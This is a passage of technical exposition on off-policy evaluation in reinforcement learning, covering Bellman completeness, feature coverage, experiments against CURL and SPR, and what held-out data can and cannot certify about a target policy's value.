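Mφ(s, a) = γE[φ(s′, π)] and ρᵀφ(s, a) = R(s, a)

on the data. Conversely, these equations imply completeness if M has norm below 1 and W is large enough. A network can therefore learn φ, M and ρ together by predicting the reward and its own next features. If transitions are random, the one-sample loss for this task again contains a variance that depends on φ, so a learner could reduce it by choosing less informative features.

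Copying a feature leaves the linear class unchanged, and so preserves completeness, but makes the covariance singular. Chang and colleagues therefore ask for a large smallest eigenvalue of the covariance in addition to completeness. Their polynomial sample-size guarantee assumes that at least one feature map in the network class is exactly complete and has good coverage, though other maps in the class may have neither property.

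The experiments used control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with images as states, and compared the method with CURL and SPR, two self-supervised methods for learning image features. Linear evaluation was consistently more accurate with the new method's features. With features from CURL or SPR, the prediction error sometimes diverged as the number of rounds increased, as it does in the two-state example. The same happened with the new method when either the completeness objective or the coverage objective was removed. The method was about as accurate as ordinary fitted Q-evaluation from the usual starting states and more accurate from other states.

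### What an analyst can certify

Once the candidates are fixed, the analyst can use held-out records to estimate several averages in these bounds, including the 2 × 2 LSTD matrices and the ratio that defines κ for each pair of candidates. The analyst does not know which candidate is nearest to Q, but can safely use the smallest value over all pairs.

The records can also rule out a candidate f. If the average of h(f − r − γf(s′, π)) differs from zero by more than the Hoeffding bound, f is not Q. If every candidate fails this test, the set is misspecified. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a wrong candidate can pass, as in the planted-subset problem.

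The naive held-out loss also gives an upper bound on the squared Bellman error without any assumption about F, because its expectation is never smaller than that error. Its square root times √C/(1 − γ) then bounds the error in J. In the coin example, however, this bound is 3.2√C for Q itself, even though Q has zero error, and more data do not shrink the bound. The analyst would also need to know C, and estimating C requires choosing another class, for the density ratio.

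We therefore cannot establish from the dataset alone that the misspecification error is small. Every interval for J that narrows as the sample size grows requires an assumption about how close some candidate is to Q, or similar knowledge of the density ratio or the transitions. Running the target policy removes the need for that assumption. With γ = 0.9, the average discounted reward of 400 patients treated under the target policy is within 0.68 of J with 95% confidence.
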